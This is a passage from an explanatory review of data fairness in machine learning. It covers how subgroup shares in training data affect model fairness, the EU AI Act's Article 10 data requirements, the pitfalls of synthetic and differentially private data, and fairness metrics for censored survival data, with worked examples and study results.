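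They also designed a method for choosing hospitals. It estimates each hospital's patient mix, simulates a batch of recruits from each, picks the hospital whose batch would bring the dataset closest to a target, and then updates the estimate with the patients who actually enrol. The method reached the target composition better than the alternatives they tried, but the predictions were no fairer, and an idealised version that knew every hospital's composition in advance gave very similar results. Sampling designed to equalise performance often collected extra members of the majority group.

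In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) looked more closely at what happens when hospitals pool their data. They used 12 hospitals from the eICU database of American intensive care units. About half of the patients at one of these hospitals are Black, compared with fewer than 2% at another. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its patients, added 1,000 from another hospital and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group on 400 test patients.

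The study found no statistically significant relationship between the change in a group's share and the change in its accuracy. Adding the hospitals with the most patients from the group did not reliably raise its accuracy, and neither did adding those whose patients most resembled the test patients. For Black patients, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

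Outcome rates were a better guide. If 30% of a group's patients have an outcome and a model predicts it for only 10% of the group, at least 20% of its predictions for the group must be wrong. Tan and colleagues call the difference between these two rates the mean discrepancy. When adding a hospital's data reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, the model's accuracy for that group tended to rise. Part of that link is arithmetic, because the discrepancy is the difference between the shares of the group's predictions that are false positives and false negatives, and the error rate is their sum. Using the discrepancy to choose a hospital also requires labelled patient data from the place where the model will be used.

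The study's more striking examples are weaker evidence because they involve small groups. At one hospital, every added source reduced accuracy for patients classed as "Other", but a test set of 400 there would contain only about 21 of them. In a second database, adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent category included only 17 Black patients in total. The study therefore found no link between a group's share of the data and accuracy partly because it could not measure small effects. Even so, its results are a reason not to assume that adding another hospital's data will help.

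### Evidence that balance helps

The Framingham Heart Study is a strong example of why datasets should include diverse groups. It began in 1948 and recruited almost only white participants for decades. Doctors widely used a heart-risk score derived from it, but the score predicted risk poorly in other populations, as Borza and colleagues recount. When researchers kept the same risk factors but recalculated their weights using data from racially diverse participants, the score performed about equally well across racial groups.

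The clearest experimental evidence comes from a different kind of model, one that learns only from healthy chest X-rays and flags any image that looks unusual. In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) varied each group's share of the training data from 0 to 100% in three large datasets, holding the number of training images constant.

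A group's results improved almost linearly with its share of the training data. The correlation was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. The results at 0% and 100% predicted those in between with an average error of about 0.006. Between 0% and 100%, the score for women changed by about 0.09 and the score for men by 0.05.

The score they used, subgroup-AUROC, compares the share of diseased patients flagged in the whole population with the share of *healthy* members of one group flagged at the same cut-off. It therefore falls when a model raises false alarms about a group. A lack of training images from a group causes these false alarms because the model scores healthy people as abnormal when they differ from those it was trained on. An ordinary AUC calculated within each group did not show the straight-line pattern.

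Even with equal shares of men and women, the score in the NIH collection was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women.

| Dataset | Women's share of training images at which the sexes came closest | Representation rate at that share |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 70% | 0.43 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 80% | 0.25 |
| NIH chest X-rays | 100% | 0 |

An auditor who ranked these training sets by representation rate would have preferred a 50–50 split in all three cases, but in the NIH collection the fairest training set contained no men. Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups are harder to learn than others, as in Borza and colleagues' theorem, but also mention systematic labelling errors as a possible cause.

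Face recognition research has also long supported balancing groups in the training data. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) combined several photo collections into BalancedFace, a dataset designed to give equal shares to 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They trained the same type of network separately on BalancedFace and two existing datasets, then measured the share of women and the share of men that each network classified correctly.

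| Training data | Black women correctly classified | White women correctly classified | Largest gap between racial groups, women | Largest gap between racial groups, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 55.0% | 83.0% | 0.332 | 0.275 |
| FairFace | 65.0% | 79.2% | 0.195 | 0.079 |
| BalancedFace | 72.1% | 78.5% | 0.089 | 0.065 |

The gap among women fell by more than half compared with FairFace, but overall accuracy also fell slightly. The improvement was much smaller among men. BalancedFace also included infants and people over 70, whom the audit had found missing from the other two datasets.

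Balance may not explain all of the improvement. BalancedFace drew on additional collections, so the photographs changed along with the shares. Each network also appears to have been tested on images held out from its own dataset, so part of the improvement could come from an easier or different test. A cleaner experiment would have trained networks on several mixes of the same photographs and tested them all on the same images.

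### When a group's share matters

The results of these studies differ less than their headline claims suggest. Two of the studies use the NIH X-rays. In one, removing women from the training data lowered the share of women's diseases that an ordinary classifier found from 44% to 39%. In the other, on anomaly detection, the women's score changed by about 0.09 across the full range of shares. Both effects are real but modest. The studies differ most in how the effect is spread over the range. In anomaly detection, the score improves a little with every additional woman, while in Adult nearly all of the loss came when the last 20% of the women were removed.

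Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer the best explanation so far of why sensitivity to a group's share varies so much, in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They trained models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, then continued the training on 11 mixes of each pair of groups, varying one group's share from 0 to 100% while holding the total constant. On the X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the second stage included any. On the skin images, accuracy for one source of photographs was almost ten percentage points lower when the second stage included none from that source.

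How differently the model already represented the two groups internally predicted which groups would benefit. The usual explanations, namely a group's rarity in the original training data, poor initial accuracy, or an unusual base rate, did not predict this.

They measure this with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The comparison is between people with the same label, for example diseased men and diseased women. If the distance is at most ε and only the model's final layer is retrained, then changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most

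2ε + the change in overall accuracy.

With ε = 0.02 and an overall change of one percentage point, the limit is five points. The proof covers only this simple case, but the researchers found the same correlation when they retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch.

In one experiment, researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained models to tell odd digits from even ones. A model trained further on one colour did equally well on the other, because colour is irrelevant to the task. A model trained further only on the low digits did much worse on the high ones, because telling whether a digit is odd requires recognising it. Both pairs of groups had the same sizes, base rates and initial accuracy, so none of these usual explanations could account for the difference.

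In two large models for reading X-rays, balancing the training data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by image angle or the procedure used raised the average accuracy of the groups by two or three points. Many fairness audits never check such technical groupings, although they can overlap with protected groups, for instance if frailer patients more often have their X-rays taken lying down.

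Much of the conflicting evidence can be explained by how much groups differ in the patterns a model has to learn. Faces look different depending on race, sex and age, and a model that classifies faces has to account for those differences. An anomaly detector models the whole appearance of a healthy body, so any visible difference between groups affects it. Predicting employment from a table of census features mostly relies on the same patterns for every ethnic group, and removing a group from the Folktables data had no measurable effect.

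The kind of record added matters as much as the group it comes from. Adding patients from the same pool usually helped the group or did no harm. Adding patients from another hospital also introduced that hospital's other peculiarities into the data, and the model learned the wrong pattern from records with false labels.

A model's design can also affect fairness. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025) compared seven models that recognise facial expressions. They found the least bias in two older convolutional networks and the most in two transformers, though the transformers were often at least as accurate. They did not vary the groups' shares of the training data, so their study cannot show whether balanced data would have removed the difference.

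Unequal group sizes can also distort measurements of fairness. In simulations, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) found that they could reverse comparisons of how fairly models distribute their errors. The paper recommends a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see how large a difference arises by chance.

Practitioners can check Alloula and colleagues' distance before they spend money on new data, but estimates of it from small samples tend to be too high, and the smallest group in the paper's skin data had 60 images. A finding that the balance between white and non-white patients doesn't matter is also weak evidence about any one group within "non-white". Alloula and colleagues warn against using such results to justify neglecting marginalised groups, and Ceccon and colleagues give the same warning about theirs.

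### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law" and take appropriate measures against them.

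The article sets no minimum for the representation rate or for SPD. The representation gap matches its wording more closely, because the article ties the data to the people the system will be used on. Whether a small group with a gap of zero is "sufficiently" represented still depends on how many records it has and how much it differs from other groups in ways that affect the prediction.

The requirement on errors deserves at least as much attention as the one on representation, because flipped labels did much more damage than missing records. A provider who doubles a group's share by adding badly labelled records may improve the representation figure but make the data less suitable by introducing errors.

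Article 10 also covers test data, and Ceccon and colleagues would put scarce, carefully labelled records of a disadvantaged group there first. Estimating a detection rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 positive cases from the group. Many datasets have fewer than that, and a provider who uses all its cases for training cannot reliably tell whether the training worked.

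## Synthetic records that match group shares or outcome rates

Synthetic data is artificial records drawn from a model fitted to real ones. Organisations use it to share data without releasing the real records, or to enlarge a small dataset. Whoever runs the generator can also choose how many records each group gets and how often each group has the favourable label. Perfect scores on both checks are therefore easy to produce, and they don't ensure that a model trained on the data will be fair.

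### Reweighting and maximum entropy

Celis and colleagues published a method that controls both statistical parity difference (SPD) and the representation rate. It first reweights the real records. Suppose a file has 40 women, 10 of them with the favourable label, and 60 men, 30 of them with it. Its SPD is −0.25 and its representation rate is 0.67.

| Group and label | Real records | Weight per record | Weighted total |
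|---|---|---|---|
| Women, favourable | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Women, unfavourable | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Men, favourable | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, unfavourable | 30 | 1 | 30 |

A record's weight is the number of records with the same label divided by the number with the same label and group. For women with the favourable label, this is 40 ÷ 10 = 4. Scaling all the weights to add up to 100 halves them in this example. Both groups then have a total weight of 50 and a base rate of 40%, so SPD is zero and the representation rate is 1.

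A setting called τ allows unequal group sizes. With τ = 0.8, the women's weights shrink by a fifth before the scaling. The representation rate is then 0.8, but the base rates are still equal.

Weights can only repeat people who are already in the file. The remaining steps produce new ones:

1. Mix the weighted records with a uniform distribution, which gives every possible combination of attributes the same probability. Celis and colleagues use equal parts of each. The uniform part has equal group sizes and equal base rates too, so at τ = 1 the mixture keeps both scores perfect.
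2. Choose the average that each attribute should have in the output. Setting the average of a 0-or-1 sex column to 0.5 gives equal numbers of men and women. The other averages can stay at their real values.
3. Among all distributions with those averages, find the one closest to the mixture. This is the maximum entropy step. If q is the mixture and p the new distribution, it minimises Σ p(x) × log(p(x) ÷ q(x)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
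4. Draw synthetic records from p.

The solution to step 3 has the form p(x) ∝ q(x) × exp(λ · x), with one number in λ for each binary attribute. A computer has to find only those numbers, rather than a probability for every possible record. The method took 40 seconds on a version of the COMPAS data with 19 attributes and about 140 billion possible records.

The averages chosen in step 2 guarantee a representation rate of at least τ. Step 3 can disturb the base rates, so the guarantee for the statistical rate is weaker. It is at least

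τ − 4δ(1 + τ) ÷ (C + 4δ),

where C is the uniform distribution's share of the mixture and δ is the most that step 3 changes the proportion of records with the favourable label and a given group. With τ = 1, C = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the statistical rate must be at least 0.85. That is the bound Celis and colleagues report for men and women in a small version of COMPAS. For Adult the bound is only 0.23. The synthetic data did much better than either bound, at about 0.98 in both cases.

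The paper's theorems don't cover models trained on the data. Celis and colleagues instead trained decision trees on 10,000 synthetic records at a time and tested them on real people's records. The table compares men and women and includes two older methods that each adjust only one of the numbers.

| Dataset | Training data | Representation rate | Statistical rate of labels | Statistical rate of the model's predictions |
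|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Real | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Adult | Group sizes balanced | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Adult | Base rates equalised | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Adult | Maximum entropy | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| COMPAS, 19 attributes | Real | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| COMPAS, 19 attributes | Base rates equalised | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, 19 attributes | Maximum entropy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

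Maximum entropy data produced the fairest models in this comparison but reduced accuracy by two or three percentage points. Every model trained on equalised labels still had a lower statistical rate than its training data. In COMPAS, the older method brought the labels' statistical rate to 0.99, but the resulting model's rate was just below the four-fifths threshold.

### A copy with the protected attribute shuffled

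The gap between data and model can be far larger. *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) describes a synthetic dataset that is identical to a real one except for a randomly assigned protected attribute.

Suppose 500 people from each of two groups have taken out loans. In the advantaged group, 80% own a home, compared with 20% in the disadvantaged group. In both groups, 70% of homeowners and 20% of the others repay their loans. The base rates of repayment are therefore 60% and 30%, so SPD is −0.30.

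Now suppose someone shuffles the group column. Each group still has 500 records, so the representation rate is still 1. About 45% of the people in each shuffled group repaid, so SPD is close to zero. A lender trains a model on the shuffled copy, and the model approves only homeowners, because only they are more likely than not to repay. When tested on the same copy, the model approves about half of each group, so its approval rates are also close to parity.

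On real applicants, the same model approves 80% of the advantaged group and 20% of the disadvantaged group. Its SPD is −0.60, twice the gap in the original labels. Shuffling changed only the recorded group memberships, which the model does not learn from.

An auditor who checked the synthetic copy for proxies would not find the problem. Home ownership predicts group membership with an AUC of 0.80 in the real data, but only about 0.5, which is chance, in the copy. To find the problem, someone has to test the model on records of real people whose group is known, which recipients of synthetic data often can't access.

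Van Breugel and van der Schaar point to a generator called DECAF, which can guarantee that the best model trained on its output will be fair. But the publisher of the data has to know the setting in which the model will operate and supply a diagram of which attributes cause which.

### Naively fair data

Shuffling is artificial, but ordinary resampling can have the same result. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, call a dataset "naively fair" if it satisfies parity itself but models trained on it do not. Their example is a dataset that repeats the disadvantaged group's favourable records until the base rates match.

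In the loan example, the disadvantaged group's base rate has to rise from 30% to 60%. If the group keeps its 500 records, the resampled version has 157 homeowners, of whom 140 repaid (89%), and 343 others, of whom 160 repaid (47%). SPD is zero and the representation rate is 1. But homeowners are still the only people with a better than even chance of repaying, so a model with a 50% cut-off approves the same people as before, even if its inputs include each applicant's group. On real applicants, its SPD is again −0.60.

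Resampling equalised the average chance of repayment, but approval depends on how many people are above the cut-off. Krchova and colleagues, who work at the synthetic data company MOSTLY AI, therefore try to equalise the whole range of probabilities:

1. Generate ordinary synthetic data and train a classifier on it, which gives each synthetic person a probability of the favourable label.
2. Compare the two groups' probabilities at 100 evenly spaced quantiles, and fit a linear function that moves the disadvantaged group's quantiles as close as possible to the advantaged group's.
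3. Apply the function to each member of the disadvantaged group and draw a new label with the adjusted probability.

A strength setting lets users apply part of the correction. If the function would raise someone's probability from 0.05 to 0.25, half strength raises it to 0.15.

The researchers trained four types of model on the corrected data and tested them on real records, using Adult and a Dutch census file in which the favourable label is a prestigious occupation. The table gives the results for one type, CatBoost. Its SPD columns show the absolute gap between men and women, averaged over 101 cut-offs.

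| Training data | Adult, SPD | Adult, AUC | Dutch census, SPD | Dutch census, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.194 | 0.928 | 0.292 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, uncorrected | 0.197 | 0.921 | 0.293 | 0.911 |
| Synthetic, half correction | 0.091 | 0.912 | 0.143 | 0.901 |
| Synthetic, full correction | 0.012 | 0.890 | 0.020 | 0.863 |

Parity did carry over to real people here. Averaging across cut-offs makes the gap in every row look somewhat smaller, because at cut-offs near 0 or 1 any model selects nearly everyone or nearly nobody. But the fully corrected gaps varied little between cut-offs, so they were probably small at all of them. The experiments don't include a naively fair dataset, so they can't show how much better this method is than simple resampling.

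The method also has drawbacks that AUC doesn't measure. It gives women a higher chance of the favourable label than men with the same features, and a model can reproduce that difference only if it knows a person's sex or has good proxies for it. In the corrected Adult file, about 30% of women have high incomes, roughly the same as men, but the real figure for women is 11%, so anyone who used the file to study incomes would be badly misled.

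### Log disparity

Most synthetic data is supposed to resemble the real data it came from. The natural reference for a group's share is then the real dataset. Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, adapted a measure from clinical trials for this comparison:

log disparity = log( odds of belonging to the subgroup in the synthetic data ÷ the same odds in the real data ),

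where the odds are the subgroup's share divided by everyone else's share. Zero means that the shares match, and a negative value means that the synthetic data has too few of the subgroup. Bhanot and colleagues call a subgroup under-represented if the ratio of the odds is below 0.9, and highly under-represented if it is below 0.8. In natural logarithms, these limits are −0.11 and −0.22.

In *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022) used HealthGAN to generate a synthetic version of an extract of MIMIC-III, a collection of American intensive care records. HealthGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces records while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Black patients made up 9.89% of the real data and 6.53% of the synthetic data.

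- Odds in the real data: 0.0989 ÷ 0.9011 = 0.110
- Odds in the synthetic data: 0.0653 ÷ 0.9347 = 0.070
- Log disparity: log(0.070 ÷ 0.110) = −0.45

The generator had cut the Black share by a third, so Black patients were highly under-represented. Yet the representation gap, with the real data as the reference population, is only −0.034, which looks minor.

Women's share of the same data hardly changed, from 48.5% to 48.6%. But a matching share does not ensure that models trained on synthetic records will be as fair as models trained on real ones. In a second dataset, of cardiovascular examinations, women made up 65.0% of the real records and 65.5% of the synthetic ones. The equal opportunity difference between women and men was close to zero for models trained on the real records, but significantly larger for models trained on the synthetic records.

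The MIMIC-III models changed less predictably. Models trained on real data favoured white patients, while those trained on synthetic data were closer to equality on average but favoured Black patients in some of the ten runs. A researcher who studied only the synthetic data could have reported a bias that the real data did not contain.

### Combined subgroups

A generator can match the share of each sex and each race while losing most of the records for one combination of sex and race. In this invented example, both files have 1,000 records.

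| Subgroup | Real records | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 5 |
| Black men | 100 | 195 |
| White women | 400 | 495 |
| White men | 400 | 305 |

Each file has 500 women and 500 men, and 200 Black and 800 white people. Every log disparity is zero when each attribute is checked separately, but the log disparity for Black women is −3.1.

Bhanot, Qi and colleagues found a milder case in a synthetic copy of the American Time Use Survey. The shares of each sex and each age group matched well, but the copy had too few women aged 75 or older and too many men aged 25 to 34.

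The number of attribute combinations grows quickly, and many contain few real people for a generator to learn from. *MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used MIMIC-III data on 38,623 patients, of whom 2.4%, or roughly 915, were Asian. Splitting those 915 by sex and four age bands leaves an average of 114 people per combination.

Before training the generator, the method adds artificial patients to every combination of sex, race and age with fewer than 150 real patients, bringing each to 150. It keeps only artificial patients that fall within the range of the real data and that a classifier cannot easily tell apart from real ones. The generator then trains on the real and artificial records together.

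Salarian and colleagues compared the output with the original data. They used the ratio of shares instead of the ratio of odds, which makes little difference for small subgroups. Their charts divide patients by race, age, sex and whether they died, which gives 80 possible subgroups.

| Generator | Adequately represented, before and after | Highly under-represented, before and after | Highly over-represented, before and after |
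|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 31, 44 | 25, 12 | 17, 14 |
| HealthGAN | 25, 47 | 24, 13 | 26, 15 |
| CTGAN | 22, 31 | 21, 16 | 32, 26 |

The study gives a second figure, 38, for the number of subgroups that HealthGAN represented adequately after the change. All three generators improved whichever figure is used, but each still had at least a dozen highly under-represented subgroups.

Some of the misses could be due to chance. If a subgroup has 100 real patients and a perfectly faithful generator produces a file of the same size, random variation alone will put the ratio outside the range from 0.9 to 1.11 about 30% of the time. Bhanot, Qi and colleagues ran significance tests for this reason, but Salarian and colleagues reported the MedEqualizer counts without them. They also trained no predictive models on the output, so they don't know whether the better balance would have helped any patients.

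### Parity because the model selects nobody

Privacy protection can distort synthetic data further. Differential privacy, the standard approach, adds random noise so that no individual has much influence on the output. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

*Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2024) compares eight generators of this kind. Four build their records from noisy counts of how often attribute values occur together, and four are GANs. The researchers trained logistic regression models on the synthetic records and tested them on real people's records. Some of the models seemed perfectly fair. The table shows some of the Adult results at ε = 5.

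| Training data | High-income labels, women and men | Predicted high income, women and men | SPD on predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10.9%, 30.3% | 5.5%, 24.4% | −0.189 | 0.892 |
| AIM (noisy counts) | 11.0%, 30.3% | 4.9%, 24.2% | −0.193 | 0.886 |
| PrivBayes (noisy counts) | 25.9%, 34.2% | 0.4%, 6.0% | −0.051 | 0.846 |
| PATE-GAN | 12.5%, 14.4% | about 0, about 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| PATE-CTGAN | 5.6%, 5.8% | about 0, about 0 | 0 | 0.343 |

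The data from both PATE generators would pass a four-fifths test on the labels, with statistical rates of 0.87 and 0.97. The models trained on it have an SPD of exactly zero because they predict a low income for practically everyone. The PATE-GAN model was right about 89.2% of the women and 69.5% of the men, almost exactly the shares of women and men with low incomes.

The equal opportunity difference is also zero, as with the COMPAS classifier trained on flipped labels. Adding that measure to an audit would therefore not expose the problem, but looking at the two selection rates would.

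An AUC of 0.210 is worse than random ranking. The model usually ranks high earners below low earners, and reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.79. An employer or bank that used the model to pick a fixed share of people from the top of the list would mostly pick the wrong ones, and parity might disappear as well.

The PrivBayes model ranks people nearly as well as the model trained on real data, but its disparity is worse by the statistical rate. It selects men about 15 times as often as women, while the model trained on real data selects them between four and five times as often. Its SPD is still much closer to zero because it selects very few people, which leaves little room for a difference between the groups.

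Someone without access to real data might not notice such failures. Pereira and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on synthetic records, the only kind such a person would have. A model trained on the output of another generator, DP-GAN, had an AUC of 0.880 on synthetic records but only 0.667 on real ones. For AIM, the two tests agreed closely, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.886 and SPDs of −0.184 and −0.193. The model trained on AIM's output was no fairer than the one trained on real data, but a recipient of the synthetic data could at least have measured its bias correctly.

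Pereira and colleagues suspect that their datasets, all with fewer than 50,000 rows, were too small for the GANs to perform well.

### Less accurate records for some groups

Even if a group has the right share of synthetic records, those records can be less accurate than other groups'. In the synthetic time-use survey, people aged 75 or older had about the right share of records, but the data reproduced their weekly sleep pattern much less accurately than that of people aged 15 to 24.

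In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) take the real data as given and define fairness by how much usefulness each group loses when synthetic records replace it. Any measure of usefulness can be used, and a group's loss is its value with the real data minus its value with the synthetic data. A generator is fair if no two groups' losses differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A generator that reproduced the real distribution exactly would therefore count as fair, even though it would also reproduce every bias in that distribution.

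Andrey and colleagues built artificial populations to find out what makes the losses unequal. One group's records became less accurate than the other's when its share was cut from 50% to 10%, or when the relationships between its attributes were too complicated for the generator to represent. The two effects added up. Privacy noise also reduced accuracy more for small groups, because the same amount of noise distorts a small count more than a large one.

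They then used nearly 490,000 American census survey records from five states, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. For each group, they compared how often pairs of attribute values occur together in the real and synthetic data. The table gives the average total variation distance multiplied by 100, so zero is a perfect match. It covers AIM without privacy noise, first as one model of the whole population and then as a separate model for each group.

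| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Separate model for each group | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The separate models are designed to reproduce each group's share of the real data almost exactly, so their records would pass a check of group shares. Yet the errors for Black people were still nearly twice as large. Even a perfect generator would produce part of that difference, because frequencies calculated from a tenth as many records fluctuate about three times as much. But chance cannot explain most of the error in the first row, because separate models reduced the figure for Black men from 12.0 to 3.0.

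The effect on predictions was smaller. Income models trained on AIM's single-model data instead of real data lost 0.7 percentage points of AUC for white men and 1.5 for Black women.

Separate models do not reliably solve the problem. With strong privacy noise (ε = 1), they hardly improved AIM's records for Black people, and the income models lost more AUC for every group except white women, for whom the loss was unchanged. For MST, a simpler generator, separate models without privacy noise made the synthetic records for Black men much more like the real ones, cutting the distance from 16.0 to 6.9, but the AUC loss in predicting Black men's incomes doubled from 8 to 16 points. Andrey and colleagues therefore advise testing synthetic data on its intended task.

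## Survival data: both checks when outcomes are censored

The datasets described so far, real or synthetic, have an outcome in every row. A medical study that follows people until they die or relapse usually doesn't, because it ends or loses contact with many of them while they are still well. Some of the labels needed to compute SPD are then missing. The representation rate can still be computed, but it is based on headcounts, which are a poor measure of how much information such a dataset contains about each group.

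### Follow-up time and the event indicator

A survival dataset records each person's outcome in two columns. The follow-up time is how long the study observed the person, and the event indicator is 1 if observation ended because the event happened and 0 if it ended for another reason. The event may be harmful, such as death or a new arrest, or welcome, such as discharge from hospital.

Suppose a patient joins a study in 2015 and is still alive at the last contact in 2019. The follow-up time is four years and the event indicator is 0. The survival time is right-censored, because we know only that it is at least four years.

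Two functions describe the risk. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t among people who have not yet had it. The survival curve S(t) is the share of people who are still event-free at time t. They are related by

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du),

which becomes exp(−λt) if the hazard has a constant value λ. With a yearly hazard of 0.10, about 90% of people are event-free after one year and 37% after ten.

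SPD requires a yes-or-no outcome for each person. If the outcome is survival past five years, it is yes for anyone followed for longer, no for anyone who died sooner, and unknown for anyone censored earlier. Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, call statistical parity unsuitable for censored data for this reason. *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026) notes that fairness methods still typically rely on a class label. The representation rate uses only the protected attribute, so censoring does not affect it.

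### Using the event indicator as a label

The event indicator is zero or one in every row, so fairness software will accept it as a label. But a group's share of recorded events depends on both its members' risk and how long the study followed them. The hazards are constant in these two invented cases.

| | Yearly hazard | Years of follow-up | Share with a recorded event | True risk within 1.5 years |
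|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, advantaged group | 0.10 | 10 | 63% | 14% |
| Case 1, disadvantaged group | 0.10 | 3 | 26% | 14% |
| Case 2, advantaged group | 0.10 | 3 | 26% | 14% |
| Case 2, disadvantaged group | 0.20 | 1.5 | 26% | 26% |

In case 1, the groups have the same risk, but the event indicator shows a gap of 37 percentage points. In case 2, one group has twice the hazard of the other, but the event indicator shows no gap.

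Real data have the same ambiguity. *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization* (Do, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of records for White patients and 40% for Hispanic patients are censored in SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients. If an auditor read "censored" as "survived", SPD would be +0.09 in favour of Hispanic patients. They may have lived longer, or the study may have followed them for less time, and the auditor can't tell which from the event indicator alone.

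Deleting the censored records is no solution. Everyone left in the file has had the event, so the rate is 100% in every group.

### Estimating the gap between survival curves

The nearest counterpart of SPD compares the shares of each group that are event-free at a chosen time. For a harmful event,

SPD(t) = S_d(t) − S_a(t).

When the event is desirable, the event probability F(t) = 1 − S(t) replaces S(t). *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) measures the same difference at every time t, then divides it among causal pathways.

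The Kaplan–Meier method estimates each group's survival curve from censored data. At each time t_j when events happen, it divides the number of events, d_j, by the number of people still under observation, n_j. It then multiplies the shares who came through:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d_j ÷ n_j), over all event times up to t.

Here is the calculation for ten people, three of whom are alive and under observation after five years.

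| Year | Under observation | Deaths | Losses | Estimated survival | Probability of remaining uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The estimated five-year risk is 42%. The event indicator would give 30%, because it counts the four lost people as survivors. Using only the six people whose five-year status is known would give 50%.

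The estimate gets less precise as people leave. Its standard error is S(t) × √( Σ d_j ÷ (n_j(n_j − d_j)) ), which is 0.20 here. The death in year 5, when four people were left, contributes 70% of the sum. The standard error of SPD(t) is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors.

An auditor can therefore compare the groups only up to the time at which the shorter follow-up ends. In case 1 above, this allows a comparison at three years but not at ten. In case 2, the limit is 1.5 years, where SPD(t) is 0.74 − 0.86 = −0.12.

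The result also depends on the choice of t. Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, object to using yes-or-no outcomes at a fixed time unless decisions depend on that time, which they say is rare. Suppose 30% of each group dies within five years, but the deaths occur at one year in the disadvantaged group and at four years in the advantaged group. SPD(t) is then −0.30 at two years and zero at five.

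The difference in restricted mean survival time avoids relying on a single point. A group's restricted mean is its average event-free time up to a limit τ, which equals the area under the survival curve:

difference = ∫₀^τ (S_d(t) − S_a(t)) dt.

In the example with early and late deaths, the means over five years are 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 years and 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7 years, a difference of −0.9 years. In case 2, the difference over the first year and a half is −0.10 years, or about 35 days. The difference is τ times the average of SPD(t), so an early gap can cancel a later one in the other direction, and an auditor should look at the curves as well.

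A third method, inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW), weights people by the inverse of their probability of remaining uncensored. It counts only people whose status at time t is known, and gives more weight to those who were more likely to have been censored. In the table of ten people, the death in year 1 has a weight of 1, the death in year 3 has 1 ÷ 0.78 = 1.29 and the death in year 5 has 1 ÷ 0.52 = 1.93. These weights add up to 4.21, which divided by the ten people gives the same 42% as before.

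The methods give different results when the weights depend on people's features. Suppose a group has 100 mild cases, of whom 10% die within a year, and 100 severe cases, of whom 50% die. The true risk is 30%. If half of the severe cases, chosen at random, leave at the start, Kaplan–Meier gives 35 deaths among 150 people, or 23%. Doubling the weight of the remaining severe cases gives 60 deaths among 200 people, which is the true 30%.

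| Method | Data needed | Assumption about people who leave | When it becomes unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier difference at time t | protected attribute, follow-up time, event indicator | same future risk as those in their group who stay | few people in either group still under observation at t |
| Difference in restricted mean up to τ | the same | the same | few people in either group still under observation near τ |
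| Weighting by features | also the features that predict leaving | same future risk as people in their group with the same features who stay | some kinds of people almost always leave |

The last problem can be severe. If only 2% of patients with some combination of features remain under observation, each of them has to represent fifty patients.

None of these methods should treat a death from another cause as ordinary censoring. Jeanselme (2025), in *Competing Risks*, shows that doing so overestimates risk by amounts that can differ between groups.

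### When people leave because they are getting worse

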